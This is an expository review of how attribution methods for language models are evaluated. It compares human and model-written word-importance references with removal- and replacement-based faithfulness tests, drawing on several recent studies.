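
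| Model and texts | Integrated Gradients | PCA | DMDIntel | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, negative reviews | 12.2% | 13.7% | 12.6% | DMDIntel |
| Llama, positive reviews | 15.2% | 18.7% | 19.3% | DMDIntel |
| Llama, hateful posts | 50.7% | 56.9% | 45.5% | DMDIntel |
| Qwen, negative reviews | 15.8% | 12.7% | 10.8% | DMDIntel and PCA |
| Qwen, positive reviews | 19.1% | 26.2% | 25.4% | DMDIntel |
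| Qwen, hateful posts | 57.0% | 47.8% | 44.3% | DMDIntel |
| Mistral, negative reviews | 26.8% | 19.8% | 17.8% | DMDIntel |
| Mistral, positive reviews | 8.5% | 20.3% | 21.7% | DMDIntel |
| Mistral, hateful posts | 34.8% | 51.2% | 44.5% | PCA |

With Qwen on hateful posts, Integrated Gradients found fewer of the words GPT-4.1 chose than DMDIntel did (a recall of 0.60 against 0.64), but masking the words Integrated Gradients picked lowered accuracy by 57.0%, compared with 44.3% for DMDIntel. The method with the highest recall also caused the largest fall in accuracy in only three of the nine rows, the number expected if recall were unrelated to the masking results.

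In Joshi and colleagues' results for this test, DMDIntel comes last in four of the nine rows, although they write that it consistently ranks first or second. It also comes last in the same four rows when they measure the fall in the model's confidence.

They explain the results for hateful posts by saying that Integrated Gradients picks out a few toxic keywords, whereas DMDIntel finds a broader set of relevant words. That may be true for Qwen, but with Mistral, Integrated Gradients caused the smallest fall of the three methods. In an appendix, they add that finding words related to the label doesn't imply that the model relies only on them. Recall against GPT-4.1's list measures what share of those words a method finds, and a method can find most of them while ranking the ones that changed the prediction too low.

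### Calibrating a model annotator against people

Researchers can also compare annotations from several models and prompts with human annotations before choosing which to use for the reference. *Learning to Explain* (January 2026) did this to get training data for ExpNet, a small neural network that learns to predict human highlights from BERT's attention weights. These weights record how much BERT draws on one token when processing another.

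The procedure began by comparing four language models under several prompts on HateXplain, which has human highlights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the highlights best. For two datasets without highlights, film reviews and ungrammatical sentences, people then highlighted 30 examples each to guide the choice among seven prompts. The choice of model mattered less for reviews, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F-score of 0.69 and GPT-3.5 had 0.60, than for ungrammatical sentences, where they had 0.81 and 0.37. Checking a model against human highlights on one task therefore doesn't guarantee that it will annotate well on another.

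On reviews, the chosen model found 77% of the words that people had highlighted, but only 58% of the words it highlighted matched theirs. It marked about 133 words for every 100 that people marked. These figures probably slightly overstate how well the model matches people, because its prompt was chosen as the best of seven on a small sample.

The model-written highlights still contained useful information about human judgment. ExpNet, trained only on them, predicted people's highlights in HateXplain with an F-score of 0.473 ± 0.007, compared with 0.396 ± 0.008 for the best of thirteen existing methods and 0.293 for a random baseline. Some of this lead arises because ExpNet could highlight any number of words per post, while the existing methods had to highlight nine. On a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off, some gradient-based methods scored slightly higher than ExpNet.

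It is less clear who wrote the test highlights for the other two datasets. The main text says that two people annotated them independently, with alphas of 0.84 for reviews and 0.64 for ungrammatical sentences. An appendix gives the same alphas but says that two people independently verified a subset of model-written highlights. People are likely to accept a plausible suggestion, so verification would tend to raise the two people's agreement with each other and with the model. A human check is more informative if the annotators work without seeing the model's answer.

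A language model may imitate human explanations well without describing how another model works. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) studied systems that assign diagnosis codes to medical records. Evidence written by general language models matched human annotations best, while the coding systems' own evidence matched very poorly.

### Consistent errors and shared errors

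A model that gives the same ranking every time has none of the random error that makes annotator 2's ratings differ from annotator 3's. But a perfectly reliable reference can still be wrong, and repeating the prompt will not reveal a mistake that the model always makes. Methods that make the same mistake will score better for it, as they did when the annotators all underrated "short".

Nakamura and colleagues found that people and models tend to disagree among themselves on the same texts. They also compared the models with one human coder at a time. In the political science tasks with higher reliability, models agreed with that coder on about 89% of texts where the other two coders agreed with each other, and on about 66% where they did not. So a model that disagrees with a human label is not always wrong. But these were yes-or-no labels for whole texts, and a model could agree with people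 on the label and still rank the words differently.

Having several models write the reference helps less than one might expect, because their errors are related. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. If the errors of *n* models have an average correlation of ρ, the models are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

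independent ones. The average correlation among ten judges built on smaller models was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate but had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4.

If word ratings behaved in the same way, models' errors would have a correlation of 0.56. If each model's error also had a standard deviation of 0.15, averaging the three leading models would reduce the standard deviation to 0.126, compared with 0.087 if their errors were independent. Averaging a hundred models with the same correlation would only reduce it to 0.113.

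The effect can favour particular systems. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question on one leaderboard wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Using one model's answers as the reference overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

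Attribution could have the same problem if the reference comes from a model similar to the one being explained. If both models give too much weight to emotional words, a method that reports this bias in the explained model will match the reference well, and the result will look like agreement with people. In an extreme case, a method that prompted GPT-4.1 to list the important words would score almost perfectly against a reference that GPT-4.1 wrote.

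Using a reference model from another company may not prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between those from the same company (0.40). Joshi and colleagues explained predictions from three other model families, so GPT-4.1 was not ranking words for its own predictions, but it could still share biases with those models.

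Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement among models to choose which texts people should review. For word rankings, people would rank the texts where the models' lists differ most. This would miss mistakes that all the models share, so people also need to rank a random sample of texts.

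## Whether agreement with people shows what the model used

An attribution method could match human importance ratings perfectly and still be wrong about what the model used, even if the ratings contained no random error and every annotator agreed. This is because annotators can only report what they would rely on themselves or what they think a model should rely on.

### A method that loses points for being right

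In this invented case, a model sorts messages to a landlord and gives "Heating broken since Monday, please help" a 0.90 probability of being urgent. It relies heavily on "Monday" because most urgent messages in its training data mentioned that day. The second column of the table gives the probability after deleting each word. The faithful method scores each word by dividing its fall in probability by the largest fall. The other method does not reflect the model's reliance on "Monday".

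| Word | Probability without it | Faithful method | Other method | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| broken | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| since | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Monday | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| please | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| help | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Measured against the annotators' ratings, the faithful method has an RMSE of 0.507 and a Spearman correlation of 0.60, while the other method has an RMSE of 0.071 and a correlation of 1. Giving every word the same score, the mean of the annotators' ratings, would produce an RMSE of 0.373, so by squared error the faithful method looks worse than one that does not distinguish between words. Adding annotators would not help, because the annotators are right that a broken heating system matters more than the day of the week.

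Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same objection to gold labels, the correct answers that people supply for a task. An explanation should work as well for a wrong prediction as for a correct one, but gold labels reflect what the model should do. If the landlord's model marked "Monday's invoice attached" as urgent because of the word "Monday", annotators looking for evidence of urgency would find nothing to highlight. A faithful method would highlight "Monday", which the landlord needs to know to fix the model.

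Their example of the harm this can do is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation describes the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome. An odd-looking explanation would at least give the judge a reason to doubt the prediction.

### When plausibility is worth measuring

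Many explanations are meant to help users, and users' judgments are a reasonable test of these if the scores make no claim about a model. The caption researchers, for instance, wanted to know which words readers need, so people's ratings were the natural reference.

Better decisions by users are evidence that an explanation is useful, but they don't establish that it is faithful, which matters when users take the scores as a description of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though every highlight would be false as a claim about what the model used.

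Users may still notice differences that automated tests miss. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) evaluated attribution methods for summaries and answers to questions, using both automated tests and human judges. Some methods that looked similar in the automated tests differed in how faithful users thought they were. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this result concerns plausibility, even though the users were judging faithfulness. It could help a developer choose between two methods that do equally well on tests of the model.

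Another reply is that human ratings can stand in for the model's behaviour when the model is known to solve a task as people do. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) provide some evidence for this in *RIFT*, although they collected no ratings. They gave models lists of records such as "river: M" and asked for the letter paired with one key. They measured a word's influence by replacing it with another of the same kind and recording how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed. Their attribution method, RIFT, scores a word by the strongest single route of attention from it to the answer.

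In these tasks, RIFT's scores had Spearman correlations of 0.52 to 0.63 with the measured effects, while marking the words in the relevant records gave 0.65 to 0.70. Anyone who can answer the question could mark those words, so a human reference would probably have predicted the models' behaviour better than RIFT did. RIFT did better on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.68 for two models, compared with 0.60 and 0.61 for marking the answer and nearby words that also appeared in the question.

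In the record tasks, keys and letters are paired arbitrarily, so a model that answers reliably has to use the right record. Few tasks are so restrictive. In other tasks, high accuracy alone doesn't show that a model used the right evidence, because a model can recognise snowboards from the snow and be right nearly every time. The Wikipedia results also cover only questions that the models answered correctly, which for one model was 43% of those tried, so they don't show whether people could identify the words behind a wrong answer.

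### How well people guess what a model depends on

*Evil twins are not that evil* compares human labels directly with a model's behaviour. An algorithm searched for ten-token strings that made Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, produce the same continuation as ordinary text. The resulting prompts look like nonsense. After the researchers removed unneeded tokens, one reads "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides", and the model continues "to sell it to pay off her debts".

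The paper's four authors labelled each token as important or not after seeing both the prompt and its continuation. In a check of about 50 tokens, all four agreed on 63.3% and at least three agreed on 89.8%. The paper's averages imply that they marked roughly a third of tokens as important. If each had marked a third at random, all four would have agreed on about 21%.

To measure how much the model depended on a token, the researchers replaced it with each of the 10,000 most common tokens and counted the substitutes that left the continuation unchanged. A token with few such substitutes carries specific information that the model needs.

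| Tokens | Substitutes if labelled important, median (mean) | Substitutes if labelled unimportant, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 (163) | 35 (372) |
| Language-like | 2 (151) | 23 (299) |
| Digits, punctuation, code and similar | 13.5 (269) | 83 (538) |

The paper's main text gives a median of 15 instead of 35 for unimportant tokens. The median for all tokens together is also 15, so 35 is probably correct.

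People's labels contain information about the model, even for prompts that nobody would write. The difference also holds within each kind of token, so annotators were not just marking real words and ignoring punctuation. But the labels are a poor description of what the model used. The tokens people considered important had a median of 2 substitutes but a mean of 163, so some had hundreds or even thousands.

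Token position may explain part of the result. The last token of these prompts was almost impossible to replace, and it usually leads naturally into the continuation, as "decides" leads into "to sell it". Annotators could therefore do quite well by marking last tokens. The researchers don't report the comparison without those tokens.

The annotators also had an easier task than most, since they could see the continuation and knew they were judging what produced it. People who rate words for their contribution to meaning may do worse. In the same study, the researchers removed tokens from the ordinary prompts one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same, and on average they could remove 61% of them. Many of those tokens must have contributed to the meaning of the text. The model may still have used some of them, because it can be possible to remove either of two words but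 not both.

### The same method with four models

Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025), in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, studied instructions such as "Let's think step-by-step", which people add to a prompt to improve a model's answers. Their ZIP score measures the importance of each word in the instruction. They replace the word with synonyms and related words, or delete it, and count how often the model's answer changes. A score of 30 means that the answer changed in 30% of the trials. (For translation, the score is the average change in a measure of translation quality.)

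Fifteen people then chose up to three words from each instruction. Their task on the form was to imagine receiving the instruction as a hint and pick the words most crucial for solving the problem. So they reported which words would help them, not which words they thought would affect a model.

The average overlap between two people's choices was 0.47, measured as the number of words both chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. Gohari Sadr and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but the form offered few options. It listed six for "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", and two people who each picked three of the six at random would have an average overlap of 0.37. Participants could choose all three of the words into which the researchers divided "Let's think step-by-step".

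The paper compares people with models in radar plots and gives no coefficient. For people, the plots show how often they chose a word. For models, they show the share of tasks in which changing the word had a statistically significant effect. The models' values for "Let's think step-by-step" can be worked out from the paper's lists of significant words in three datasets:

| Model | "Let's" | "think" | "step-by-step" |
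|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixtral | ⅔ | 0 | ⅔ |
| Llama 2 | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |

People emphasised "step-by-step" and seldom chose "Let's". Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that the two OpenAI models align strongly with human judgment and that the two open models, especially Llama 2, align less well. The table fits that conclusion, but three words and three datasets are weak evidence. The human values are also the same for all three datasets, because people were asked about mathematical, algebraic and common-sense problems together. But GPT-4o mini depended on "step-by-step" in the two mathematical datasets and on "think" in the common-sense one.

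Every row of the comparison uses the same method, ZIP, so the differences in agreement with people probably come from the models. On a separate test with known answers, ZIP found the right word in 90% of prompts for both GPT-4o mini and Llama 2. A researcher who had only compared ZIP with human ratings on Llama 2 might have blamed the method for low agreement that seems to come from the model.

ZIP scores and human ratings also differ in how they treat words that lower a model's accuracy. Removing "step-by-step" from the "deep breath" instruction improved GPT-4o mini's accuracy. ZIP gives the word a high score because it counts any change in the answer, for better or worse. Someone who was choosing helpful words and knew the word's effect on the model would be right to leave it out.

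### One human ranking, several things to explain

Even a faithful method has no single correct ranking of the prompt tokens. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to explain the logit, log-probability and probability of the same generated token. The three rankings differed considerably on average across 120 short questions.

| Quantities compared | Spearman correlation | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
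| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row may seem odd, because a higher probability always means a higher log-probability. The reason lies in the gradients. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, then

$$\nabla \log p_k = \nabla z_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j \qquad\qquad \nabla p_k = p_k \nabla \log p_k$$

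The gradient of the logit involves only the chosen token, while the gradient of the log-probability also involves its competitors. A prompt word that raises every logit equally would matter for the first but not the second. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by $p_k$, so at any single point the two would rank the words identically. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, and $p_k$ changes along the way, so the two sums weight parts of the path differently.

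A human ranking cannot match all three rankings exactly. If two rankings have a correlation of $r$, no third ranking can have a correlation above $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$ with both, which is 0.86 when $r$ is 0.47. For all three rankings together, the limit is about 0.84. A human ranking could be fairly close to all three, or it could match the logit ranking exactly, and then a method that explained the log-probability correctly would score only 0.57. We can't tell from annotators' instructions which ranking is right, because nobody asks people to distinguish a word's effect on a logit from its effect on a probability.

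Attribution results also depend on which tokens a study scores. When Nguyen included the model's earlier output tokens, they received 29% of the attribution, compared with 25% for the question. Holding those tokens fixed and scoring only the prompt changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, with a correlation of 0.63 between the two versions. Annotators who see only the prompt cannot assign any importance to the output. Nguyen warns that a large share for the output does not mean the prompt mattered little, because the attribution explains only the next token, not how the prompt shaped the whole response.

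These figures come from one method and one model, and some of the disagreement may be numerical error. Integrated Gradients scores should add up to the change in the output between the empty input and the real one. When Nguyen tested this on the same model, using the logit as the output, the sum was off by a median of 47% even with 200 steps along the path.

### References that need no annotators

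Instead of asking people, researchers can build prompts where they think they know which tokens the model uses, or alter prompts and measure what the model does. Each approach relies on an assumption rather than annotators' opinions.

| Reference | A good method should | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Injected words | Score random inserted words low | The inserted words do not affect the response |
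| Predetermined key words | Score the key word highest | No other word matters as much |
| Removal | Score a word highly if deleting it changes the output | The model treats damaged text as it treats normal text |
| Replacement | Score a word highly if swapping it changes the output | The chosen substitutes are a fair comparison |

When Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP with injected words, they had Llama 3 rate the words directly for comparison. The gap between original and inserted words was 0.019 in Llama 3's ratings, barely above the 0.017 for random scores and below TokenSHAP's 0.033. They don't report how many prompts they used, so it is hard to tell how much of these gaps is due to chance.

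The test can't support the paper's claim of better alignment with human judgments either, because no annotators took part. The closest thing to a human judgment is the researchers' assumption that random words should not matter. They could have checked this assumption by comparing the model's responses with and without each inserted word.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 20 prompts, such as "Say the word green", each with a predetermined key word. They compared ZIP with LIME, an established method that removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results.

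| Model | ZIP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 100% | 55% |
| Mixtral | 95% | 80% |
| Llama 2 | 90% | 55% |

For GPT-4o mini, ZIP alone was right on seven prompts and LIME alone on one. A split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time if the methods were equally good, but ZIP's lead on all four models makes chance an unlikely explanation. The scoring was lenient because it counted a tie for the top score as correct. With GPT-3.5-turbo, ZIP gave the key word and another word the same top score on three prompts.

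The test's design also favours ZIP. A prompt counts as answered only if the model outputs the key word exactly, so replacing "green" with "blue" is almost certain to cause a failure. ZIP measures importance by making replacements like that, whereas LIME only removes words. The key word is not always the only one that matters. In one of the paper's examples, deleting "Print" from "Print the digits 123" changed GPT-4o mini's output from "123" to "One". LIME was marked wrong for choosing "Print", although the model did depend on that word.

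Removal tests need no special prompts. Their results can also disagree sharply with human-style references. In the DMDIntel study, the method that found the most reference words was also the one whose selected words, when deleted, lowered accuracy most in only three of nine comparisons. But deleting words can leave text unlike anything in the model's training data. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, explain that the model may process such text differently, so the test may not show how it processed the original.

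Removal tests also usually treat words as independent, which Jacovi and Goldberg list among the assumptions behind such tests. The tests can therefore underrate words that repeat each other, as the caption annotators can. Deleting such words together would reveal their influence, but there are usually too many combinations to try them all.

A softer version of the test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and blanks out the embeddings of the others. If the method has found the right words, the output should stay close to the original. Huang and Chan point out that this test favors methods that give high scores. On the autumn-poem prompt, method P would keep 0.75 words on average and method Q would keep 2.9, so Q would probably win because the model would receive more of the prompt. They correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that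 every method keeps the same number of words on average. For P, a power of about 0.27 would raise the average to 2.9. The adjustment leaves P's ranking of the words unchanged, and the comparison no longer depends on how large its scores were.

### Measured effects are noisy too

Replacing a word produces readable text more often than deleting it, but the result depends on the substitute. In nine sets of prompts covering four models, Jin and colleagues replaced each tested word twice, with different random words of the same kind. The effects of the first and second replacements had average Spearman correlations of only 0.59 to 0.71. Among the less relevant words, the correlations were 0.29 to 0.44, so the order of those words was mostly noise.

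The attenuation formula applies here with replacements in place of annotators. Jin and colleagues estimate that a perfect method would reach a correlation of only 0.86 to 0.91 with the average of two replacements. They call the estimate heuristic, partly because their correlations are based on ranks. RIFT's overall range of 0.52 to 0.68 is some way below this ceiling, but against a single replacement it did 77% to 96% as well as the other replacement.

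Taking more measurements is much easier than adding more annotators. By the same formula, ten replacements per word would raise the ceiling to about 0.97. Jin and colleagues measured one replacement for every token of a prompt in 4.4 seconds with the smaller of the two models they timed, so ten per token would take less than a minute.

Repeating the test doesn't remove errors that all the substitutes share. If every substitute for "Monday" were another weekday, the test would measure the effect of naming a different day, but not the effect of naming a day at all. A model that treated all weekdays as signs of urgency would appear not to use the word.

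If the model samples its answers, as it did in the ZIP study, its randomness adds further noise. Gohari Sadr and colleagues therefore also sent the unaltered instruction repeatedly, and called a word significant only if changing it altered the answers more than repetition alone did. In one of their examples, GPT-4o mini solved a problem about book-club fees correctly, then got it wrong when "unrelated" replaced "irrelevant" in the instruction. We can't tell from a single pair of answers whether the new word caused the mistake or the model would sometimes have made it anyway.
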